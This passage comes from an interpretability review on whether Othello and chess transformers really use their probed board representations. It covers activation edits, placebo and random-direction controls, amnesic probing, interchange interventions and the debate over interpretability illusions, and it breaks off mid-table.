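They also edited smaller models. A model with four layers and one attention head responded much as the eight-layer model did, but a one-layer model did not respond, even though a probe could read its board. The one-layer model may still use the board to choose a move, because the edit came after its only layer, too late to affect any use of the board inside that layer. Only the output matrix came after the edit.

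Baldwin overwrote the whole board at once. He chose a target score for every combination of square and state, multiplied these scores by the pseudo-inverse of the probe's matrix, and replaced the entire activation with the result. The new activation lies in the span of the probe's 192 rows and is zero in the other 320 or more dimensions, so any information the probe does not read is lost. Even so, when he inserted the board from a different game after layer 4, the model clearly separated that board's legal moves from its illegal ones.

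Across roughly 28,000 such replacements, the model gave the least probability to illegal moves when he edited layer 4 or 5. The model mostly went back to the true board after earlier edits, and after later edits the activation lacked calculations the model needed to choose a move. The probes were most accurate at layer 6. In Karvonen's 8-layer chess model, the probe was also most accurate around layer 6, but edits worked best at layer 5. A researcher who edits where the probe is most accurate will therefore tend to edit slightly too late.

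The best layer to edit also depends on which fact is being changed. Baldwin changed whose turn it was by adding the "black to play" direction, and this worked best after layer 1. The middle layers then recomputed the board with the two players' discs exchanged, though with some mistakes. The model stores each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, so it has to compute whose turn it is before it can compute who owns each disc.

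A single edit in the right layer can be enough to change the model's predictions. Baldwin flipped two discs at once by adding vectors only after layer 4, and the predictions matched the new board almost perfectly. But Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers may survive an edit, or that the network may repair itself afterwards. The strength of the edits probably explains part of the difference. Karvonen had to make single-layer edits much stronger than edits spread over several layers, and found that the single-layer edits depended heavily on the choice of layer. Repeating an edit makes it less sensitive to the choice of strength and layer.

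### How strong an edit should be

If an edit is too weak, the model keeps the true board, and if it is too strong, other facts change as well. The right strength may vary from one position to another. To estimate how much better his edits could be, Karvonen tried a range of strengths for each move. At least one strength gave legal moves about 98% of the time, compared with 92% for the best fixed strength.

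He presents the 98% as an upper bound because the researcher can only find which strength works by checking the model's moves against the edited board. Trying many strengths also gives an edit more chances to succeed by luck. If an unreliable edit had an independent 50% chance of success at each of ten strengths, at least one would work 99.9% of the time.

Karvonen also tried a rule that does not look at the moves. Let $A$ be the activation, $P$ the probe's vector for the piece and $V$ the vector to subtract. After an edit of strength $s$, the probe's score is $A \cdot P - s\,(V \cdot P)$. Setting this equal to a target $t$ gives

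$$s = \frac{A \cdot P - t}{V \cdot P}$$

so every edit ends with the same probe score. With a target of −10, this worked 1 to 2 percentage points worse than one fixed strength for all positions. Bringing the probe's reading to the same level each time evidently does not bring the model's own reading to the same level.

The tensor product edits of Lee and colleagues raise the same difficulty. Their probe reads a board from a binding matrix, which contains one term for each square. To change square $s$ from state $c$ to state $c'$, they alter the matrix by

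$$\Delta B = r_s\,(f_{c'} - f_c)^\top$$

where $r_s$ is the vector for the square and $f_c$ is the vector for a state. They then use a pseudo-inverse to find the smallest change in the activation that produces $\Delta B$, rescale it, and add it at every layer. For several squares they add up the changes. They compared this with adding rows of an ordinary linear probe, and both methods brought the average error close to zero on 1,000 test cases, including cases with several edited squares.

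However, the experiment tested ten edit strengths, from 0.25 to 2.5, for each square in each test case, so two squares allow 100 combinations and three allow 1,000. If each reported result comes from the best combination, the near-zero errors show that suitable strengths usually exist, but not that a researcher could choose them without checking the answer. The null intervention involves no such choice, so part of the improvement over it could come from the search. The search may also hide a difference between the two kinds of edit, since one uses a reading direction and the other uses a vector obtained by inverting the reader. A test with one fixed strength might have shown which was better.

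### Edits that spilled over or failed

Baldwin tested edits beyond single flips, with mixed results. He could put a disc on an empty square with one vector at one layer, although in training every occupied square was either one of the central four or had its token in the move list. But when he flipped the disc on A1 from white to black, the disc on B2 also became black in the model's representation. Flipping A1 alone should not have changed the legal moves, but the model now gave a low probability to B4, which was still legal on the board he intended. B4 was illegal on the board that the activations now described, so the model's output was correct for that board.

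Baldwin suggests two explanations. Either the model stores the two squares along overlapping directions, or the probe for A1 has learned to predict A1 partly from B2. The algebra of reading and writing directions allows both, and in either case a different vector might change A1 alone.

Li and colleagues tried to prevent spillover by penalizing changes in the probe's readings of other squares. The penalty did not reliably reduce errors in the model's predicted moves. With edits starting at layer 5, the average error was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, with no clear trend as the penalty grew.

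The main benchmarks may understate the side effects of edits. Lee and colleagues required every target board to be legal and kept only edits that change the set of legal moves. The second condition would exclude the A1 edit. Edits that should leave the legal moves unchanged are a useful test of side effects, because any change in the predicted moves is an error.

Baldwin judged that flipping ten or more discs by adding separate vectors was "clearly infeasible", since every vector disturbs its neighbours. This was one reason for trying the whole-board replacement, which sets all 64 squares together and so accounts for overlaps between the probe's directions. The replacement was less precise than a good single-square edit. The board showed some noise in later layers, probably because attention heads were still bringing in information from the true game. Lee and colleagues showed that local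 edits can be combined, but searching over strengths soon becomes impractical, because ten squares would require ten billion combinations.

Some facts were hard to edit even though probes could read them. Baldwin trained another model on games in which each player favoured one corner of the board, choosing the legal move closest to it 80% of the time. A probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy. Adding the direction for a different corner sometimes changed the model's top move, but the model still gave the old corner's move a higher probability than most others. A stronger edit made the model give all moves similar probabilities, legal or not. The edit also disrupted the model's representation of the board, which later layers gradually restored. A probe trained on the original model, which had never seen such players, still identified the corner 93% of the time, presumably from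 where the discs were. So the direction probably mixed the player's preference with the position, and he could not change one without the other.

### What a successful edit establishes

For single squares in Othello, the evidence is strong enough that Cao and colleagues now cite board edits as an established result. The later layers must be combining the edited square with the rest of the board, because the added vector could not produce the observed changes by acting directly on move scores. The vector for a flip on E4 is the same in every game, but the moves it should make legal or illegal depend on the surrounding discs, so the flip makes C4 legal in one position and may make it illegal in another. A vector that acted directly on move scores would also work at least as well in the last layer as in the middle ones, yet last-layer edits do almost nothing.

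Changing the activations along these directions is therefore enough to change the model's moves as the rules predict. This makes the board a causal world model as the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues defines it, because the board controls some aspect of the output. The paper calls a world model "causally complete" only if it determines the whole output. Baldwin's whole-board replacement comes closest to testing for completeness, because it keeps only what the probe can read. The model still separated legal from illegal moves, but its probabilities were less even than on a real game, so either the replacement was inexact or the model also needs something that the board does not contain.

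## When does an edit show that the model uses the representation?

A board edit can change a model's moves as the rules predict even if the model does not ordinarily rely on the edited directions. The edit may change some other fact that has the same effect, or act through a part of the network that does nothing on real inputs. Each condition in the table guards against one such possibility.

| Condition | Error it guards against |
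|---|---|
| The researcher predicts the new output in advance, and few other changes would produce it | Counting general disruption as success |
| Random and placebo directions of equal strength fail to produce it | Crediting one fact with an effect that many directions have |
| The researcher measures side effects | Crediting the target with the effect of something else that changed |
| Removing the direction harms the behaviour that needs it | Mistaking a possible influence on the output for one that normally operates |
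| The edited activation resembles ones the model produces | Switching on a pathway that is normally inactive |
| The result holds on new cases, without tuning for each case | Searching until some edit works |

### Predictions and placebos

Othello allows very specific predictions. After E3 and D3, black is to move and has five legal moves. Flipping one disc changes them as follows:

| Board | Black's legal moves |
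|---|---|
| True board | C2, C3, C4, C5, C6 |
| E4 flipped | C3, C5 |
| D4 flipped | C2, C3, C5, C6, D2, D6 |

General damage to the model would probably not remove C2, C4 and C6 while leaving C3 and C5 in place. By contrast, a fall in a chess model's win rate is weak evidence for a skill direction, because general damage could also cause it.

A placebo direction is a meaningful direction for a different concept, added at equal strength. The D4 vector is a good placebo for an edit to E4. It should remove only C4 and add D2 and D6. If it also removed C2 and C6, the effect of the E4 vector would not be specific to E4.

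Beating random directions is an easier test to pass. In $d$ dimensions, a random vector of length 1 has a typical component of $1/\sqrt{d}$ along any given direction, or about 0.04 in Othello-GPT. A random edit therefore typically moves the activation about 4% as far along the direction for square E4 as an edit of the same size made along that direction. Passing this test shows that the choice of direction matters, but most directions that later layers respond to would also pass.

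Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, ran this control on language models. Adding a direction for "Chinese rather than English" at layer 18 of a 24-layer model made 99.4% of the characters in its answers Chinese, while random vectors of the same length made only 2.7% Chinese. General disruption cannot explain a gap that large. A direction for a third language, or for formal style, would be a stricter comparison.

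### A pin direction and its placebo

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a 2026 study of a chess transformer with 270 million parameters, shows how much difference a placebo can make. Ruoss and colleagues trained the model to evaluate moves without searching ahead. The study looks for absolute pins rather than piece locations, because the model reads the position directly and a probe for piece locations would reveal little. A piece is in an absolute pin when it stands between its own king and an enemy bishop, rook or queen (a "slider"), and so cannot legally leave that line.

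A linear probe identified pins much more accurately than three baselines. One baseline used bitboards, which record only where each piece stands, so the probe was not just reading the pieces' locations. The others used an untrained model and random labels. When the study then applied mean-difference patching along the pin direction, the model's value prediction changed. By the usual standards, these results show that the model represented pins and used that representation.

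The placebo was a direction for a broader concept, a king and a sliding piece on the same line. At equal magnitude, it changed the value prediction more than the pin direction did. The two directions were nearly orthogonal, so the placebo's effect did not come from a large overlap with the pin direction.

This doesn't show that the model ignores pins, because it might use both concepts, with the alignment of king and slider mattering more to its evaluation. But editing along either direction changes the value, so we can't attribute the change to pins. Low overlap between the directions doesn't show that the effect is specific to pins either, because later layers can respond to orthogonal directions in similar ways.

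The study also scored the individual moves. Patching often moved the model's value output into a different bucket but rarely changed the recommended move. This can happen when an edit shifts every move's value by a similar amount. For example, if the best two moves have winning chances of 62% and 55%, and the edit lowers every move's chance by eight points, the model still recommends the same move.

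A prediction about particular moves would better reflect what a pin means. A pinned piece usually can't recapture off the line of the pin, so a capture on a square that only this piece guards becomes safe. Adding a pin to the activations should make the model more likely to choose that capture for the opponent, without affecting unrelated moves. The alignment placebo should not have the same effect when a second piece blocks the line.

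Patching was most effective at a different layer from the one where the probe was most accurate, both in this model and in a 9-million-parameter version. The board edits described earlier showed a similar mismatch, and Davis and colleagues found one in their chess model.

*Playing Dumb* (2026) studies a chess transformer that simulates players of different strengths. It likewise separates whether chess concepts can be decoded from whether the model uses them to choose moves. One of its tests fine-tunes the part of the model that selects moves, to find out whether the representations for weak players retain knowledge that could support stronger play. Success in such a test shows that the retrained part can use this knowledge, but not whether the original part did.

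### Removing the information

If a model needs a fact for a task, removing that fact should make the model worse at the task. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property and deleted the activations' components along the probe's directions. They repeated this with new probes trained on what remained, until a new probe did hardly better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the reduced activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

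The table gives their results for unmasked words, which BERT identifies correctly 94% of the time without deletion. The last column shows the effect of deleting the same number of directions chosen at random from the 768.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
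| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but deleting them did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from deletion. But the deletion came just before the output, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The result also depends on whether the words are masked, as they mostly are in BERT's training. With masked words, deleting phrase starts lowered BERT's accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9% and deleting phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, both slightly larger drops than random deletion caused.

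The large drop for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence. Deleting 738 of 768 directions leaves only 30 and loses 87 points, but random deletion alone loses 82. The result for broad part of speech is stronger evidence, with a loss of 32 points against about 4 for random deletion.

Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had deleted more than the property. They gave the correct label back to the model as extra input and fine-tuned the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for four properties and almost fully, to 92.7%, for the detailed part of speech. It reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so deleting that property had also removed other information.

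The two-square example from earlier sections shows how repeated deletion causes such damage. The activation is $h = a\,u + b\,v$. Suppose the two squares have a correlation of 0.5. The first probe finds the clean reader for $a$, and deleting its direction leaves the single number $0.6a + b$. This number has the same sign as $b$, which matches $a$ on 75% of boards. A second probe can therefore still predict $a$ better than chance, so the procedure deletes the remaining direction too. This removes all information about both squares, although the aim was to remove only $a$.

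Neighbouring discs in Othello are correlated, so repeated deletion for E4 would probably damage the squares around it. Deleting only the two probe directions for E4, as Singh and colleagues did, is more targeted. The researcher would still need to pass the reduced activation to the model's later layers. After the moves E3 and D3, the model should become less certain about C2, C4 and C6, which depend on E4, and keep its predictions for C3 and C5. As with board edits, the researcher might have to repeat the deletion at later layers.

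The value that an edit gives a component also matters. Deleting the component sets it to zero, a value the model may never produce. Srivastav instead sets it to its average over the calibration data. Even the average can be unusual for a fact with two values, since it may lie between the clusters for "mine" and "yours".

A lack of damage is also inconclusive, because a model could depend on a direction under ordinary conditions and still perform well without it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite work in which normally inactive backup components took over when researchers disabled the usual ones.

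### Completeness and side effects

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures two properties of an edit. Completeness is how thoroughly the edit changes the representation of the target, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. (This is different from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.) Reliability is their harmonic mean,

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

where $C$ is completeness and $S$ is selectivity. An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 has a reliability of only 0.45, so a thorough edit cannot make up for heavy side effects.

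The study found a trade-off between the two properties, and no method was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear edits were more reliable in early and middle layers, and linear edits in later ones. Methods that remove a concept were far less reliable than those that change it to another value. This favours flipping a disc over deleting the information about who owns it, although the two edits test different things.

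More reliable methods also had a greater effect on the models' behaviour. A weak effect may therefore mean that the edit was poor, not that the model doesn't use the representation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the opposite risk, that a more powerful edit may cause more "collateral damage" to other representations. Without measuring that damage, a researcher cannot tell whether the output changed because of the edit to the target or because of the damage.

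### Taking the new value from a second input

Interchange interventions, such as the copying edits of Arora and colleagues, don't require the researcher to choose a value or a strength. The researcher copies part of the activation from the model's run on one input, the source, into its run on another, the base. If the copied part represents a fact, the model should continue as though the base input had the source's value for that fact.

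In Othello, suppose the base game is E3, D3 and the source game is E3, F3. Black moves next in both, but E4 is black in the base and white in the source. Copying the whole activation from the source into the base would change all four squares where the boards differ. Copying only the component along E4's direction should change only E4, so the model should predict C3 and C5.

Causal abstraction uses edits to test a complete explanation of what a network does. Geiger and colleagues developed much of the method for neural networks. The researcher starts with an algorithm that might describe the network. For Othello, the algorithm could work out the state of each square and then apply the rule for legal moves. The researcher matches each intermediate variable to a part of the activations, swaps in values from another input in both the algorithm and the network, and compares their outputs. Interchange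 intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the outputs agree. If they agree on every swap, the algorithm faithfully describes the network for those swaps.

The direction to copy between runs is often unknown, so distributed alignment search (DAS) trains one to make the network's output after the swap match the output of the hypothesized algorithm. Probes are trained on labels and mean differences are computed from average activations, so neither is optimized for the swap's effect on the output. DAS can therefore find effective directions that these methods miss, but it can also find directions that work for reasons unrelated to the model's normal computation.

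### Working through an inactive pathway

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this problem with a network of three hidden units, which take the values $(x, 0, x)$ for an input $x$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals $x$. The first unit varies with the input but is not connected to the output. The second is connected but dormant, since it is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

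Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Copying the third unit gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and the expected output of 5. Copying along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives the same output. The two original activations differ by $(4, 0, 4)$, and the component of this difference along the direction is $(2, 2, 0)$. The new activation is therefore $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This edit gets the right output by adding half of the disconnected unit's difference to the dormant unit, while the third unit, which normally carries the value, stays unchanged.

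Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". Its method depends partly on which name came first. The researchers used DAS to find a direction for this order in the hidden units of one MLP and another in the residual stream after the same layer.

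| What they copied | Reduction in preference for the correct name (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| All hidden units of the MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

(The first measure compares log-odds, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means invisible to the three attention heads that do most of the work.)

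Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a part that cannot influence the output by itself. Copying every hidden unit slightly strengthened the correct answer, so the MLP as a whole wasn't carrying the information. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream because everything a layer contributes at a position passes through it.

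Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They argue that real activations can vary along directions that later components ignore, so a faithful representation may also contain a disconnected part. In the three-unit network, they remove this part from the third unit's direction, which everyone accepts as faithful. Copying activations along the remaining direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test appears to reject a faithful direction.

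That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues copy along the subspace that the vector spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1, and the output is then 5. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen their objection, but here rescaling removes the objection. But the rescaled test also gives 5 for the illusory direction, because with a single output the effective parts of the two directions differ only in length. We therefore can't tell from this small network whether the test distinguishes good directions from bad ones, so the GPT-2 results matter more.

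Wu and colleagues consider the MLP result a null result because copying along the direction changed only 4.2% of answers. In their own experiments, the figure was about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. They also point out that halving a preference means little if the model was nearly undecided to begin with. But GPT-2 preferred the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average, and cutting the log-odds by 46.7% reduces that to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect even if it rarely changes the answer.

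Makelov and colleagues concede that an MLP could contain two real representations whose effects cancel, and that copying along one direction separates them. They think this is unlikely to occur in every MLP where such a direction exists. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation, but either way a researcher should compare an edit along one direction with a swap of the whole component, and be suspicious if only the first has an effect.

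The board edits in earlier sections act on the residual stream, where this kind of error is less likely but still possible close to the output. Othello-GPT has only 60 output vectors, so after the last layer at least 452 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions have no direct effect on the model's scores, except through normalisation.

The example also shows that an edit can be faithful even if the network could never produce the edited activation. In the small network, the first and third units are equal on every real input, so no real input produces $(1, 0, 5)$, the result of the faithful edit. The illusory edit differs in that its effect comes from the normally dormant unit.

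### How flexible can the map be?

A nonlinear map from activations to an algorithm's variables might capture facts that no direction can. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that causal abstraction becomes trivial without limits on the map. The paper considers maps that reversibly convert an activation into another vector of the same size. The researcher converts activations from two inputs, swaps the coordinates assigned to a variable, and converts the result back.

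They prove that such a map always exists, for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's variable and store it in the assigned coordinates. After the swap, the inverse map only has to return an activation that leads to the required output. In that case, the map performs the computation that the experiment attributes to the network.

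The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They used the same name-completion task with language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the researchers could align the algorithm with them too. The largest began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training. A linear map's accuracy rose along with the model's own and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

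On a task that involves comparing pairs of vectors, interchange accuracy for one of the three algorithms stayed near 50% with every kind of map, including the flexible ones. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear maps. The results on untrained models still show that high interchange accuracy means little without a limit on the map's flexibility.

Restricting the map to linear functions keeps most of the computation in the network, but even a single direction can fit arbitrary outputs if a researcher trains it to, as happened with DAS on the control task of Arora and colleagues. A direction fixed in advance gives stronger evidence. If a vector trained only to read E4 also changes exactly the moves that depend on E4, its training cannot explain why it changes those moves.

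A probe restricted to a linear map can miss a fact that the model tracks, as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT did when they used colour labels.

Li and colleagues used a nonlinear probe for their early gradient edits, but the triviality result does little to weaken this evidence. They trained the probe on board labels instead of the model's moves, and the probe performed poorly on an untrained network. Linear vectors later produced similar changes in the model's moves.

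### Testing probe vectors and mean differences

Probe vectors and mean-difference vectors must meet the same conditions, but they tend to fail different ones. Suppose the activations for "mine" and "yours" form clouds of the same shape, as in the derivation of the Fisher discriminant. Adding the full mean difference to a "yours" activation then gives one exactly as typical of "mine" as the original was of "yours". A probe edit usually moves the activation somewhere less typical.

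To compare them, measure an edit $\delta$ in units of the natural variation within a cloud:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\Sigma = \sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\delta}$$

By this measure, the smallest edit that changes the discriminant's reading $w \cdot x$ by a given amount points along $\Sigma_W w$, the mean difference. In the two-square example with uncorrelated facts and a noise variance of 0.25, shifting by the mean difference moves the average "yours" activation exactly to the average "mine" activation. An edit along the discriminant that changes the reading by the same amount leaves it about 0.9 standard deviations from the "mine" average.

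A mean difference also has no component along a dormant direction in which the activations never vary, because both groups have the same average there. In the three-unit network, the mean difference is proportional to $(1, 0, 1)$. A probe can have any weight on the second unit, because that unit is always zero and the weight never affects a prediction. Starting the probe's weights at zero or penalising large weights keeps this weight from being arbitrary.

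An edit can produce a typical activation without being specific to the intended square. When neighbouring squares are correlated, editing with the mean difference may produce an activation that is typical of the model but represents the wrong board, in which case the edit fails the test for side effects.

A strong edit can take either vector outside the normal range. Srivastav expresses strength as a multiple of the average gap between activations for the two languages. The edit that produced 99.4% Chinese characters used five times this gap, so it is better evidence that the direction can control the language than of how the model normally chooses one. An edit in the opposite direction at the same layer used twice the gap and reduced Chinese characters from 89% to 0.3%. Strong edits in late layers often made the models repeat themselves or produce other degenerate text.

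Researchers should report the strength of a board edit as a multiple of the natural gap between "mine" and "yours" for that square. When they add a vector at every layer, the total change may be much larger than any single addition suggests. They can easily check whether the edited activation's component along the vector at each layer falls within the range seen in real games.

The researcher must also choose the layer and strength without looking at the test cases. Wu and colleagues criticise part of Makelov and colleagues' work for training a direction on one pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. A direction that turns "Paris" into "Rome" for one pair of landmarks may do nothing for another. Arora and colleagues trained each direction on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 100 others, while Srivastav used two separate collections of text.

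For board edits, the test games should also be separate from those used to choose the layer and strength. If a researcher searches for the best strength of a probe vector in each position, the mean difference, placebo and random vectors should each get as many attempts as the probe vector.

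## Does the model choose its moves from the board it represents?

Editing the board a model represents changes the moves it predicts, but this doesn't show how much of the model's ordinary play depends on that board. A model could represent all 64 squares and use them for some predictions, but make others with shortcuts that need only a few squares.

### Legal moves before the board

If the model computed the board and then derived the legal moves from it, the board should be complete in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by finding the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly. They compared that layer with the earliest one at which the model's output matrix, applied to the intermediate activation, ranked every legal move above every illegal one. From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes complete in an earlier layer than the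 board, and this happened more often towards the end of the game.

Requiring all 64 squares to be correct is strict, so Nanda and colleagues also tried two looser criteria, and the pattern remained under both. One required 90% of the squares to be correct, and the other required only the squares that make each legal move playable.

Legal moves also become easier to guess as the board fills. After 54 moves, six squares are empty. If five of them are legal, a model with information only about which squares are empty would guess the right five one time in six. If all six are legal, it would always be right. That information is available after the first layer's attention heads, long before probes can recover who owns each disc. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simple late-game circuit might combine "empty" with features such as "surrounded by my discs".

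But board edits still work in this part of the game, with an average of only 0.112 errors. Nanda and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The model may contain several circuits for predicting legal moves, only some of which use the whole board. Or early layers may make a rough prediction from simple cues, and later layers may refine that prediction using the board.

The late-game edits don't show which hypothesis is right, because Nanda and colleagues added their vector at every layer and so would also have affected any shortcut that reads the same directions in early layers. A more informative test would apply the same edit only from a middle layer onwards, in both mid-game and late-game positions. If it changed the moves only in mid-game positions, the late-game moves would probably come from a computation in earlier layers.

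### A bag of heuristics

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, studied how the model computes the board and how it gets from the board to the moves. In both steps they found many small rules, each tied to a few particular squares. They think the model probably has no single compact algorithm, although they could not rule one out.

One neuron in an early layer follows a rule for updating the board. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is right when the disc on A4 has trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But A4 may have trapped discs only along a diagonal, leaving B4 and C4 as "mine". The neuron still fires in that case, and the model takes more layers to reach the correct state. Lin and colleagues often saw a square's probe reading rise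 and fall from layer to layer, as expected if the model adds up many rules that are usually but not always right.

Other neurons turn the board into moves. After E3 and D3, for example, black may play C2 because C2 is empty, D3 is white and E4 is black. An idealised neuron could detect this with

$$\text{ReLU}(e_{C2} + y_{D3} + m_{E4} - 2)$$

where $e_{C2}$ is 1 if C2 is empty, $y_{D3}$ is 1 if D3 is "yours", $m_{E4}$ is 1 if E4 is "mine", and each is 0 otherwise. The output is 1 when all three conditions hold and 0 in every other case. The neuron can then raise the score for C2.

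Lin and colleagues count 1,036 patterns, each a straight line with an empty square at one end, the player's own disc at the other and opposing discs between them. In 76 of them, the empty end is one of the four central squares, which are never empty, so only 960 can make a move legal. The researchers found 610 neurons that detect one or more patterns for a single move with an F1 score above 0.99. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 (numbered from 0) cover 75.2% of the patterns. With a cutoff of 0.9, neurons from all layers cover 90.6%. If these percentages are out of 1,036, the neurons cover about 81% and 98% of the 960 possible patterns.

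Removing one pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and hardly affected the other squares. Removing one in the last layer raised the probability of its move by 15%. Pattern neurons in that layer seem to lower the probability of legal moves, perhaps because training on random play rewards equal probabilities. Some neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because edge and corner squares are rarely legal early in a game. Lin and colleagues suspect that these neurons influence the predictions, which they would do without using the board.

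It is less clear whether a bag of heuristics counts against a world model. Commenters on the post pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If it ran them all at once, it would look like a mass of unrelated rules. A transformer also cannot compute the current board from the finished previous one, because that board appears only in a late layer, which the early layers at the next position cannot access. The early layers have to work out the flips from partial information, and rules that are probably right are a reasonable way to do that.

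I think the readers are right that local rules are compatible with a real board representation, since a neuron that detects the C2 pattern takes the states of three squares as input. The heuristics do count against the idea that the model applies one general flipping rule everywhere. Little comparable work exists for chess, although Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposes an algorithm by which a chess model computes its board.

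### Testing the rules

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons. For each one, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the state of every square, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. Each path through a tree contains at most four tests, such as whether D3 is "yours", so it can be read as a rule. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

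The researchers then replaced these neurons' activations with the trees' predictions, and the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Replacing the activations with their averages sharply reduced accuracy. Since the trees see only the board and the latest move, the board must largely determine what these neurons contribute to predicting legal moves. Trees trained on the board as probes read it from the model, instead of the true board, did about as well.

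A more specific test removed only the neurons for one line. After E3 and D3, C3 is legal along both a row and a diagonal, so the model should still predict it as legal when the diagonal's neurons are removed. Singh and colleagues avoided such cases by comparing positions where a move is legal along the chosen line with positions where it is legal along a different line.

| Effect of removing the neurons for one line | Move legal along that line | Move legal along the other line |
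|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability (points) | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Moves left with under 10% of their original probability (%) | 28.7 | 9.4 |
| The same, outside the central 4 × 4 squares (%) | 34.4 | 7.9 |

The effect is specific but incomplete. The average fall in probability is about twice as large as in the control. Singh and colleagues describe the effect as five to ten times stronger, which fits only the stricter thresholds outside the centre. Even there, about two thirds of the moves kept more than a tenth of their probability, which the researchers take as a sign of mechanisms they have not found.

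The trees may account for some of the missing effect, because a line with three opposing discs needs five conditions and a path through a tree can hold only four. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Maar on circuits that are not rule-based and that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next.

### One position, several move orders

If the model's predictions depend only on the board and the player to move, it should treat the same continuations as legal after any two move orders that reach the same position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into tests that need no access to activations.

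"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" starts from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that for any two distinct states of a minimal finite automaton, some continuation is valid from one and invalid from the other. That continuation may be many moves long, so checking only the next move can miss a serious error. In one of the paper's examples, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A model that always gives every column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board, but its next move is valid in more than 99% of states.

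For the compression test, Vafa and colleagues take two Othello openings that lead to the same board. They sample 30 continuations from the model after one opening, using only moves with a probability above 1%. The pair passes only if every move in these continuations also has a probability above 1% after the other opening.

The distinction test uses two different boards and the continuations that are legal from the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts from the first board and rejects from the second. Precision is the share of continuations the model accepts from the first board and rejects from the second that are in fact legal only from the first.

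| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on random games passes easily, which is good evidence against any shortcut whose predictions depend on the order the discs were played. The heuristics of Lin and colleagues must therefore correct one another well enough that the order of moves leading to a position hardly affects the model's predictions.

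The championship model's zero is harder to interpret. With 30 moves left, 30 continuations contain about 900 moves. If the predictions after two openings disagreed on one move in 200, independently, a pair would pass about 1% of the time. The order of moves can also carry information about the players, even when the board is the same. A model trained on human games could reasonably give a poor but legal move a probability of 1.2% after one opening and 0.8% after another, and would then fail the test.

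Vafa and colleagues also replaced some of each model's moves with other legal moves chosen at random, and let the model continue.

| Share of moves replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% |
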